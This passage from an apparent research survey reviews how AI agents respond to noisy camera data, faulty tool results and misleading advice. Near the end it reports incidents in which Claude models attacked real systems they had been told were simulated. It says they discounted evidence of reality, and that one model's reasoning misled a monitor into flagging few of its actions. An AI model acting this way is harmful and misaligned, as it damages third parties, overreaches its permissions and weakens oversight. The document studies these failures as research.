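Both Lockbox models date from 2024, and Zenkri and Brock leave open whether newer ones show the same effect. The closest later experiment is the Puzzle Box task in *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, October 2026). A chain of sliding bolts locks a lid, and a simulated robot has to find the order in which they open. In some episodes the agent can see which bolt blocks which. In others a cover hides this, and the agent has to learn it by pulling bolts and watching what moves. The agent can make up to 200 decisions.

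| Model | Success, locks visible | Success, locks covered | Mean decisions, visible → covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% | 85 → 120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% | 106 → 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% | 94 → 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 34.6% | 107 → 175 |

In 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan, so repetition has not disappeared. A second pull can be reasonable for a robot whose gripper may have slipped, but repeated pulls use up decisions just as the Lockbox loops do. The experiment does not replicate the Lockbox effect, because nobody falsified the outcomes. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every covered puzzle with accurate observations, which leaves almost no room for noise to help. If the Lockbox effect does come from loops, it should be small or absent in a model like Astra and might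 persist in Opus 5.5, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Across all ten tasks, which take place in simulated kitchens, the best model succeeded in 24% of episodes. In the three models analyzed, the largest group of failures, at 38% to 41%, occurred because the agent never obtained the evidence it needed. The agent had usually seen the drawer or box that held the missing object, often five or more times, but hadn't opened it. When objects started out of view or under a cover, success fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, and all the additional failures were due to missing evidence. Agents handled objects no worse once they had found them.

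*AMIGO* (2026) tested the effect of a false report more directly. A model had to identify an image by asking yes-or-no questions, and the benchmark reversed one answer at random while keeping the rest accurate. Qwen3-VL-235B recovered from the false answer in only 43.0% to 58.7% of cases, depending on a threshold in the benchmark.

### Errors in cameras and position estimates

Robots receive several kinds of observation at once, and the effect of an error depends on how the system uses the observation. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation systems, some of which include a language model, on corrupted inputs. VLFM, which uses a vision-language model to help choose where to explore, lost at most a couple of points in poor light. But its success rate fell from 50% to 0% when the researchers added random errors to its depth images, which record the distance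 to each point in view. The same kind of corruption cut L3MVN's success rate from 50% to 2%, but WMNav's only from 55% to 49%. Jiang and colleagues attribute WMNav's smaller loss to its design, in which the vision-language model reasons over color images and bad distance readings mostly don't affect its decisions.

The same pattern appears when a robot's information about its own position is wrong. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. Completely corrupting the arm position reported to the model left its success rate at 97%, probably because the camera images also showed the arm. Adding position errors of 2 cm to the controller that moves the arm reduced success from 96% to 47%.

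Mobile robots often estimate their position by adding up their own movements, a method called odometry, in which small errors accumulate. *ERA* (2026) simulated this over 1,000 episodes. At the highest noise level, the robot's final estimate was off by an average of 0.96 m and 11.4°, yet it kept 95% of its original success rate of 70.1%. Success didn't fall steadily as noise increased, but with 1,000 episodes a difference of a point or two between levels can easily arise by chance. Success fell more sharply in *AVALON* (2026), which guides a robot along a route through a stored map. It succeeded in five of five trials with accurate odometry, three of five with low noise and one of five with high noise. The two studies measure noise differently, so they do not show which system tolerates more error.

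*An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested GPT-6 Astra with altered camera views while it directly controlled two simulated robot arms, using eight layouts it had solved under normal conditions. Astra succeeded on all eight with every image upside down. It succeeded on six with the images mirrored, six with the main camera missing, and three with only the camera on its right wrist. It also succeeded on three when each movement ended about 10 cm from the position it had requested, which is an error in action rather than observation. Astra's usual success rate on this task is 84%, so only the drops to three are clear signs of harm.

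The model sometimes corrected itself during these runs. In one mirrored episode, it detected that the other arm was closer to the scissors and switched arms. The software helped by reporting after every movement how far the arm had ended up from its target, so the model could check the images against a second source.

A final decision can also look robust because it never depended much on the observations. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026), eleven vision-language models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, explored simulated buildings during an evacuation alarm and chose the safest room in which to gather people. Dense smoke reduced the share of objects they saw by 25 to 39 percentage points. Strong darkness reduced the share of seen objects that they recorded correctly by 28 to 31 points, and motion noise made the recorded positions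 less accurate. None of this significantly changed which room the models chose among those they had entered. But swapping the names of two rooms, with everything else unchanged, shifted the choices of seven of the eleven models.

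## Wrong, incomplete and missing tool results

Most LLM agents observe their environment through software tools, and a wrong tool result can look exactly like a correct one.

### One call, from request to result

Wang and colleagues illustrate tool noise with an airline passenger who asks how many suitcases reservation WUNA5K allows. The agent chooses a flight tool and passes it the reservation number. In a typical system, a wrapper (a small program between the agent and the service) turns this call into a request to the airline's API. The service looks up the booking, and the wrapper returns the answer to the agent as text. When everything works, the text describes an economy ticket from Chicago to Philadelphia with one bag.

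An error can enter at any of these steps. The agent may send the wrong reservation number and get accurate data about someone else's booking. The wrapper may drop a field or cut off a long list, and the airline's database may be wrong. The agent sees only the final text. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, argues that investigators should examine the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. The tool at the end of the chain is not always the cause of a silent failure, which is a failure that produces no error message.

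For the baggage question, a faulty result could take any of these forms:

- an open failure, such as an error message that the reservation service is unavailable;
- a partial result, which gives the number of bags but leaves out the ticket class;
- a changed format, with the right data under unfamiliar field names;
- a plausible wrong value, such as a first-class ticket with three bags;
- a misleading addition, such as a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free.

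A failed command is useful as a warning only if the agent responds to it. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves then overwrote all but one file. This can happen because some systems treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before it. In a post that Slashdot quoted, Gupta reported that he could not find the folder and that the agent eventually told him the files were gone. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. The case rests on one user's report and doesn't show how common such losses are.

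### Whether agents notice

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent errors, gave five models a broken calculator. The models had to solve 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), after being shown the calculator's answer. The researchers had changed one of the answer's digits, added or removed digits, or reversed its sign. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, and some did far worse than without a calculator. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that external evidence can overwrite a correct answer that a model already holds strongly.

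Adding a short warning to the prompt that the tool could be wrong, and asking the model to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 81%. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, went from 86% to 89%.

Agents in the middle of a longer task are harder to help. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026, tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, with almost no difference between timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments. They treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in only 58.8% of trials. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

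These false alarms make an agent's suspicion weak evidence that a result is wrong. If one result in ten were wrong, an agent with these rates would correctly flag about 6% of all results and wrongly flag about 24%, so only about one alarm in five would concern a wrong value. The rates depend on a model's judgment of what each agent wrote, which agreed with a human's in 86% of cases. An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

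The study also tested two Claude models with an instruction to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues got a different result, possibly because their models had a single output to judge, whereas these agents were also following a plan. The wording of the instructions differed too, since Sun and colleagues stated outright that the tool could be wrong.

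### ToolRobustBench and the source of a failure

*ToolRobustBench*, published in August 2026, compares the damage from errors at different points in a tool call. Its tools are small local programs, such as a route finder, that always return the same output for the same input. The main experiment used 48 tasks covering 16 tools, with each task altered in 14 ways at three levels of severity. Seven models attempted every version, for a total of 15,456 instances including the unaltered runs. The models succeeded in 97.9% of the unaltered runs.

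| What the experimenters altered | Example | Average success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | A clear name becomes an internal code | 91.8% | 6.1 points |
| The user's request | A late change contradicts the main goal | 77.3% | 20.6 points |
| Execution and its status messages | A timeout follows part of the answer | 68.8% | 29.1 points |
| The tool's output | A field is missing or holds an old value | 45.5% | 52.4 points |

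Altered output hurt every model most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with it, at 56.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowest, at 31.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 75% on the unaltered tasks run with this family, so the alterations don't explain all of its low score.

Missing information was much harder for agents than anything else. Average success was 14.2% when the experimenters removed evidence from the output, compared with about 56% across the other three ways of altering it. Even without the removed-evidence cases, average success was lower than for any other family.

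Some of the tasks with missing evidence may have had no solution. A human annotator judged that the right answer was at least partly recoverable from 41 of 60 altered outputs, but from only seven of the 20 most severe cases. If the tasks were impossible for the 19 outputs judged unrecoverable, and the sample is representative, impossible tasks explain about 8 of the 52 points lost to altered output. They explain more if tasks with only partly recoverable answers were also impossible.

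The benchmark also traces each failure back to the first stage that went wrong. Suppose a user wants a metro route to an exhibition and says that the travel time alone is not enough. If the agent picks the travel-time tool, its arguments may also fail to match the expected ones, but the benchmark attributes the failure to the choice of tool.

A program separates the two without using a language model. It checks, in a fixed order, whether the tested model made a call, used a valid format, named an existing tool, chose the right one, supplied every argument, gave each the right value, and got the right result. It then compares the error it finds with the errors that this type of alteration should produce. If the error could have followed from an earlier mistake, the program works backward to the earliest stage that fits.

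By this method, an earlier mistake caused 64% of failures after altered execution, 35% of failures after altered tool names and descriptions, and 0.3% of failures after altered output. In the failures after altered output, the agent had nearly always called the tool correctly but then used the result incorrectly.

The researchers tested the attributions on 98 failures by asking whether correcting the first faulty stage would have rescued the task. It would have in 71, but 48 of those contained only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures in which one error had led to others are a better test, and the correction worked in 23 of them. It worked in none of the 22 failures with several independent errors.

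The attributions can also help identify a suitable fix. Adding familiar names beside the obscured tool names raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 21 to 30 out of 30. On another set of tasks where the difficulty was also tool choice, a prompt to reason carefully about arguments left the score at 21 out of 30. But the method requires knowing what the experimenters altered, information that an operator investigating an ordinary failure doesn't have.

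### Replacing one result and letting the agent continue

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reported a much more encouraging result. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that returned unaltered results. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

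Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, but in 54.8% of all judged runs they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when it was fluent but wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

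The gap between 87.5% here and 45.5% in *ToolRobustBench* arises mainly because the agent in the HotpotQA runs can search again after a bad result, and every later result is true. *ToolRobustBench* requires a decision within a single call, so an agent that receives a damaged result has to extract the answer from it or fail. The choice of tasks also contributes, because the HotpotQA study used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly.

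A correct answer in these runs does not prove that the agent changed its mind or acknowledged an error. The agent may have found the right fact in a later search before the false one mattered, or the model may have remembered the answer from its training data, which probably included Wikipedia.

*RITE*, the replay benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shows that agents often fail after a bad tool result even when repeating the call would return the true value. In October 2026, they tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. At the step where each agent took over, the history contained the true value, an open failure or a plausible wrong value. The models succeeded in 72% to 83% of tasks with the true value, 51% to 56% after an open failure, and 28% to 40% after a plausible wrong value.

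After a silent error, the agents called the original tool again in only 147 runs, roughly one in ten. In 87 of these, the latest result matched the true value, and in the other 60 it matched neither the true value nor the false one. In runs where the agent noticed something wrong, it succeeded 65.5% of the time when it called the tool again and 38.7% when it did not. Some agents got usable evidence and still failed, for example by merging two topics when the task asked for one.

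The results probably differ from those on HotpotQA because agents are less likely to come across the truth by accident. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a profile tool lists a user's interest as "blockchain" when the correct label is "local sports". No model could remember this from training, and an unrelated later call is unlikely to correct it. The researchers also wrote each question so that its answer depended on the altered value. Category errors, in which a label was too broad or too narrow, were the most harmful. Agents kept only 18% of their normal success rate after these errors, compared with 61% when the error replaced one item with a similar one.

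### Tool noise during whole tasks

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang et al., February 2026) shows the effect on longer tasks, testing models up to GPT-5.2. On average across all reported models and settings, tool noise reduced success from 64% to 42% on airline and retail service tasks, from 41% to 32% on delivery and in-store tasks, and from 36% to 29% on search questions. On the airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, fell from 58% to 31%.

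Confusing user instructions did less damage, reducing success to 56% on the airline and retail tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a vague request from general knowledge but cannot work out a flight record it has never seen. On the delivery and in-store tasks, though, confusing instructions were nearly as harmful as tool noise, reducing success to 33%.

The damage from each type of tool noise varied by task. These figures are averages over the 16 model settings with a full breakdown:

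| Tool result | Airline | Retail | Delivery | In-store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72% | 72% | 48% | 55% |
| Open failure | 58% | 32% | 21% | 38% |
| Incomplete | 55% | 39% | 43% | 29% |
| Wrong facts | 71% | 48% | 42% | 51% |
| Misleading addition | 58% | 52% | 46% | 44% |
| Irrelevant detail | 57% | 65% | 47% | – |

Wrong facts lowered scores by 24 points on retail tasks and by almost nothing on airline tasks, while irrelevant detail did more harm on airline tasks. The table omits the in-store scores with irrelevant detail because they match the normal scores to the decimal in all 16 settings. Separate runs are very unlikely to match that closely, so the omitted scores probably don't measure the effect of the noise.

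Open failures did the most harm on retail and delivery tasks, although agents usually notice them. In *RITE*, open failures did less harm than silent errors. The results probably differ because noticing a failure helps only if the agent can still get the information. Agents in *RITE* can, but when a service stays down, an agent may be unable to finish the task even if it knows exactly what is wrong.

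Results on timing also conflict. In most models Wang and colleagues tested, noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise at the start or end. They suggest that agents are cautious early on, commit themselves in the middle, and have few choices left at the end. In *RITE*, errors near the start did the most harm, perhaps because more of the later work depended on them, even though agents noticed them more often. But *RITE* has only 13 errors near the end, so its comparison is rough.

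Extra reasoning is not a reliable defense. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and suggest that reasoning models build elaborate explanations around the noise. But under tool noise on airline and retail tasks, six of the eight models they tested with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their success when reasoning was on.

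### Successful tasks with bad data behind them

An agent can use a false value and still pass the task's test. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two normal runs of the same task left the environment in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool returned a plausible wrong value, the figure was 60.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing a tool lowered it to 39.9%. The wrong value looks harmless because the test compares only the final records, which don't change if an agent reads a false account balance and reports it to the user.

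*Outcome Monitors* (2026) looked for this kind of hidden damage, using faults based on real incidents in working systems. A corrupted value spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes the researchers could track, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed. The paper's automatic checker caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as a missing required field, but only 6 of 27 with the error inside plausible text.

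The risk is greater when the agent can change records. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing*, also from ICML 2026, made necessary lookups fail in airline tasks and then examined what the agents changed. Each change needs support from either a successful tool result or information that the rules allow the agent to take from the user. Some agents worked around the failed lookup and completed the task, but made changes without that support. A test that checks only the final booking would count such a change as a success if the agent guessed correctly.

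## How agents weigh an observation against what they already believe

An agent usually has some view of a question before an observation arrives, whether from its training, its instructions or an earlier step. It then has to decide how far the observation should change that view. For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

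odds after = odds before × Rʷ

R is how many times more likely the observation is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no", and w is the weight the agent gives it. The correct weight is 1. In the health-check example, where R is 9, one "down" result should raise the probability that the service is down from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent that gives the result too much weight, for example by counting it twice (w = 2), reaches 0.9. An agent that ignores it (w = 0) stays at 0.1.

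LLM agents make both errors, and they can also reach the right belief but still make the wrong decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) compared models' reliance on an imperfect partner with the choices that would minimize expected cost. Giving the models the correct probabilities fixed some errors but introduced new ones.

### When a tool result overturns a correct answer

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback can leave tool-using agents worse off than matched agents that receive no evidence about the task. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents adopted corrupted results from each of three tools more than a third of the time on average, although they sometimes questioned the result or stated the correct answer in their reasoning.

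Correct tool results can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model initially gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which was that 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85, 3) are both right. It then ran Python, which confirmed that the two were equal. After reading this result, the model switched to an option that contained only the number and gave it a probability of 0.99.

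The study compared answers with and without Python or Wikipedia on four sets of difficult questions. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it split the cases by whether the model's initial support for the correct answer was stronger than the estimated support from the tool. Where the model's own support was stronger, using the tool changed the answer from right to wrong in 15.2% of cases and lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 11.3 percentage points. In the other cases, only 0.5% of answers changed from right to wrong, and the average probability rose by 22.7 points. The second group was five times as large, so the average probability rose by about 17 points overall.

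Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because confidence in the correct answer has further to fall when a model starts out right. To allow for this, the researchers kept each case's starting confidence and shuffled the changes in confidence among cases of similar difficulty from the same dataset. Where the model's own support was stronger, the probability of the correct answer fell from above one half to below it in 15.3% of the real cases and 10.2% of the shuffled ones. About two thirds of these reversals therefore need no special explanation.

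The paper explains the rest with a model of how a tool's evidence changes a belief:

ρ = (1 − λ)η + λν

Here η is the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool call, ν is the value the tool's evidence suggests, and ρ is the result. The authority λ runs from 0, where the model ignores the tool, to 1, where it defers completely. If η is at least the average of ν, the best λ is 0.

That conclusion holds only if the agent averages the two opinions instead of adding up the evidence. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and an independent tool that is right 70% of the time agrees. Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence to 95%, but averaging with λ = 0.5 lowers it to 82%. If the tool disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the agent's confidence from 90% to 79%. A well-calibrated agent should keep its answer in both cases but use the tool's answer to adjust its confidence.

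The way a prompt presents a clue also affects how much weight the model gives it. The researchers took cases in which tool use had overturned a confident correct answer, extracted one misleading clue from each, and presented it to the model in different ways. Averaged over three models, the clue reversed the answer 69% of the time when it appeared in a prompt asking the model to reflect, 50% as a tool result, and 44% as background context. When the prompt presented it as a tool result but limited how much authority the model should give it, the rate fell to 19%. These rates overstate how often such clues succeed in general, because the researchers selected cases where a correct answer had already been overturned. The differences between the rates are more informative and suggest that asking a model to reflect is a poor defense against a misleading clue.

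Tools that interpret images can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to tools such as text recognition and object detection. The answer changed from wrong to right 11.8% of the time and from right to wrong 9.9% of the time. A smaller sample included 309 calls in which the tool was wrong but the agent's visual judgment had been right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

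The figure of 43 in 309 (about 14%) is weak evidence that wrong outputs cause the reversals. A model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its labeling disagreed on 35% of the sample. The rate may also be no higher than the rate across all calls. If the agent had the right answer before about 70% of all calls, which is close to its final accuracy, then it lost that answer after about 14% of those calls.

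A controlled test in the same paper is more convincing. Liu and colleagues showed the agent images containing a known object and replaced the detector's output with a text message. When the message said the detector had found the object, the agent gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When it said the detector had found nothing, the average was 0.142. Instructing the agent to distrust tool outputs that contradict the image raised this lower average only to 0.461.

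### Two ways to protect an earlier belief

CASE, the remedy proposed in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, answers each question at least twice, once with tools and once without. It gives each run a certainty score:

c = 1 − H/log n

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the n answer options, a measure of how spread out they are. The score is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if every option is equally likely. CASE adds up the scores for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total, so with only two runs it chooses the answer from the more certain one. With a larger budget, it adds runs until the two sides agree by a wide enough margin or the side due for another run has used up its budget. The next run goes to the losing side if they disagree, and to the side with the narrower lead if they agree by too small a margin.

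Given one run with tools and one without for each question, CASE was 2.0 to 3.8 points more accurate, depending on the model, than choosing at random when the two disagreed. When only the run without tools was right, CASE kept its answer 60% to 81% of the time. When only the run with tools was right, CASE chose it 51% to 71% of the time, so protecting earlier beliefs meant rejecting 29% to 49% of the tools' corrections.

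CASE also needs a second full run, a fixed list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities. Its main weakness is that the model's certainty is a poor guide in some of the most important cases. In 98.2% of wrong tool-assisted runs where the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer, the model still gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8.

ToolGate blocks some tool calls before they happen. A small classifier takes in the run's text so far, the proposed call, and a few facts such as the type of tool and whether the agent has already used it. It then estimates whether the call is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the score is below 0.5, the software skips the call and sends the agent a fixed message. The classifier doesn't receive the image or the tool's output, so it protects a correct belief only by keeping evidence away from the agent.

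Unlike CASE, ToolGate saves computation. After training on other datasets, it cut Qwen3-VL-30B's token use by 36% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.2% compared with 70.8%. Training on examples from the same benchmarks raised accuracy to 72.5%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, average accuracy also barely changed, but it fell by more than a point on each of two tests with high-resolution images. A gate may block the only tool call that would have revealed a small detail.

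Much of ToolGate's benefit comes from learning which tools seldom help. A version given only the tool's type reached 72.1% accuracy. When the agent was asked to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile, it called tools more than twice as often and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

### Planted solutions that agents ignore

Agents can also give an observation too little weight, even when it would solve their task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), they added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working folder. For AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing email), they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7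 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

"Saw" means that the agent read something containing the file name or help text. "Used" counts any command that refers to the solution, even one that only opens the file. The planted file raised gpt-oss-120b's success on Terminal-Bench from 44.5% to 55.9%, but the planted command raised its success on AppWorld only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

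An agent might have a good reason not to use a planted solution, such as suspecting a trap or regarding the solution as cheating. It would then have understood the observation and chosen not to act on it. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution they didn't use. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases the agent stated that it preferred its own approach. In most cases the agent never mentioned the solution. Some agents mentioned it only in passing, including one that listed "solution" among the available apps and then moved on to the phone app.

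This largely rules out stated suspicion, but it doesn't show whether agents avoided cheating. The judge had no separate category for cheating, and an agent trained to avoid shortcuts might avoid them without writing down why.

Three other results make unspoken avoidance less likely on Terminal-Bench. Renaming the file README.md, a name that doesn't suggest cheating, left gpt-oss-120b's rate of use almost unchanged at 37.5%. More reasoning raised the share of discovered solutions it used from 18% to 46%, even though it also gave the agent more time to think of objections to using them. Use also rose, from 37% to 53%, when a message asked the agent to consider whether anything it had just seen was relevant, which drew attention to the file without giving permission to use it. Telling the agent to run the file raised use to 95%, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations because the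 instruction also gave permission.

The evidence is weaker on AppWorld. The help text made the shortcut explicit, and gpt-oss-120b almost never used it at any level of reasoning. Neglect is still the simpler explanation because agents rarely mentioned the command, but some may have learned to avoid anything that looks like an answer key, which would be desirable during an exam.

Adding a file editor to the basic command line improved gpt-oss-120b's success on the original software repairs but reduced its use of planted solutions from 17% to 11% in one agent program and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look up what they expect to need, because tool outputs in the training examples nearly always fit the plan. This may explain why agents trust a false tool result they requested yet ignore a useful file they didn't ask for. None of these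 studies tested that explanation directly by giving agents the same information both on request and unprompted.

### Instructions and advice that do not fit the scene

When two sources conflict, giving one too much weight means giving the other too little. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, studied conflicts between a household instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to turn the instruction into formal goals for a robot. The researchers created four kinds of mismatch:

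- adding an absent object to the instruction;
- removing an object that the task requires;
- replacing the names of objects with synonyms;
- replacing the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that every required object is missing.

The unrelated scenes caused the most trouble. In VirtualHome, one of two simulated environments, the share of missing objects that models mentioned in their goals ranged from 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71% for Qwen-14B. GPT-4o mentioned 61%. The rates were lower in the other environment, BEHAVIOR, where instructions describe the required movements more directly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned none.

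Some of the other errors that *HEAL* counts as hallucinations are less serious than the term suggests. One is writing "washing machine" when the scene lists a "washer", which could make a robot fail because its software needs exact names. Another, which would do little harm, is adding the goal of not touching a printer when the instruction warns against bumping into one but the scene contains no printer.

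Telling the models which objects were missing helped more than general feedback. With unrelated scenes, it reduced Llama-3-8B's rate from 66% to 25%, compared with 59% for general feedback. But avoiding absent objects doesn't guarantee a sensible plan. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and chose a pair of trousers instead. These models had read the scene correctly but didn't conclude that they should stop.

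*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a benchmark in which every task is possible but the advice may be wrong. In one navigation task, a manual written in summer tells the agent to turn left at some green firs and red bushes. The agent arrives in winter, sees snow-covered firs and bushes in the right place, and walks on to look for green and red ones. In a cooking task, the guide tells the agent to harvest corn at the farm, where the corn isn't ripe. The agent finds corn in the store but won't buy it because the guide named the farm.

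| Advice for navigation | People | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 85% | 63% | 58% |
| Contains false details | 72% | 72% | 19% | 31% |
| No longer fits the environment | 78% | 65% | 24% | 31% |
| None | 44% | 30% | 32% | 32% |

GPT-4o mini did worse with false advice than with none, while GPT-4.1 mini still gained a great deal from it. In a dungeon game, though, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 12% of the time with false advice and 16% with none. People given false advice in the game succeeded 44% of the time, but only five took part, and they attempted a subset of the tasks.

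Warning the agents that their advice might be flawed had mixed results. It raised success from 48% to 60% in cooking tasks where stored ingredients had disappeared, which is easy to notice. It lowered success from 22% to 16% in navigation tasks where the advice gave the wrong number of steps. It also lowered success from 65% to 58% in cooking tasks where the advice was correct, because agents doubted good instructions. A general warning makes agents trust all advice less, but they need to do so only when the advice conflicts with what they see.

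### Discounted evidence that the internet was real

A strong initial belief can persist despite a large amount of contrary evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents from cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they took harmful actions against real systems.

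The clearest case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

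An internal research model showed a smaller gap. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% during the incident. This model had tested at length whether the internet was real before deciding it was a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

Some gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't spent hours working under an instruction that described a simulation. If a model starts out 99% sure that its environment is simulated, and each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, one or two signs should barely change its belief. After five independent signs, however, the probability that the internet is real should be about 71%. A model can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the simulation copies everything perfectly, since no observation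 would then count against it. But a perfect copy is much less likely to begin with than an ordinary simulation, so the instruction gives it little support.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because it was based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission.

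Further tests showed that Mythos 5 could acknowledge that its target might be real without changing what it did. Anthropic replayed one harmful step, adding signs just before it that the environment was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it took the step about as often as before. It stopped taking the step only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

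The model's own recent actions also weakened the effect of new information. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The need to finish the task probably also contributed. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end the exercise without penalty, the model ended it every time within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

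These findings come from a few incidents, and models graded many of the responses. The comparison of evidence in and out of context is also imperfect, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original models mostly raised the question themselves. This difference could explain why Mythos 5 did not address whether 27% of the outputs were real, but not why it described 72% as simulated.

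In simulated versions of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. However, the two newer models took these actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated. The results therefore give only limited evidence of how the models would respond to signs that their surroundings were real.

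Mythos 5's explanations also misled a second model that was monitoring for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results.

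## Observations that have gone out of date

An observation can go out of date in the seconds between a screenshot and a click, the minutes between reading a file and relying on it, or the weeks between saving a note and reusing it. Checking again would usually reveal the change, but the agent has to know that it needs to check, and the state can change further while it does.

### Between the screenshot and the click

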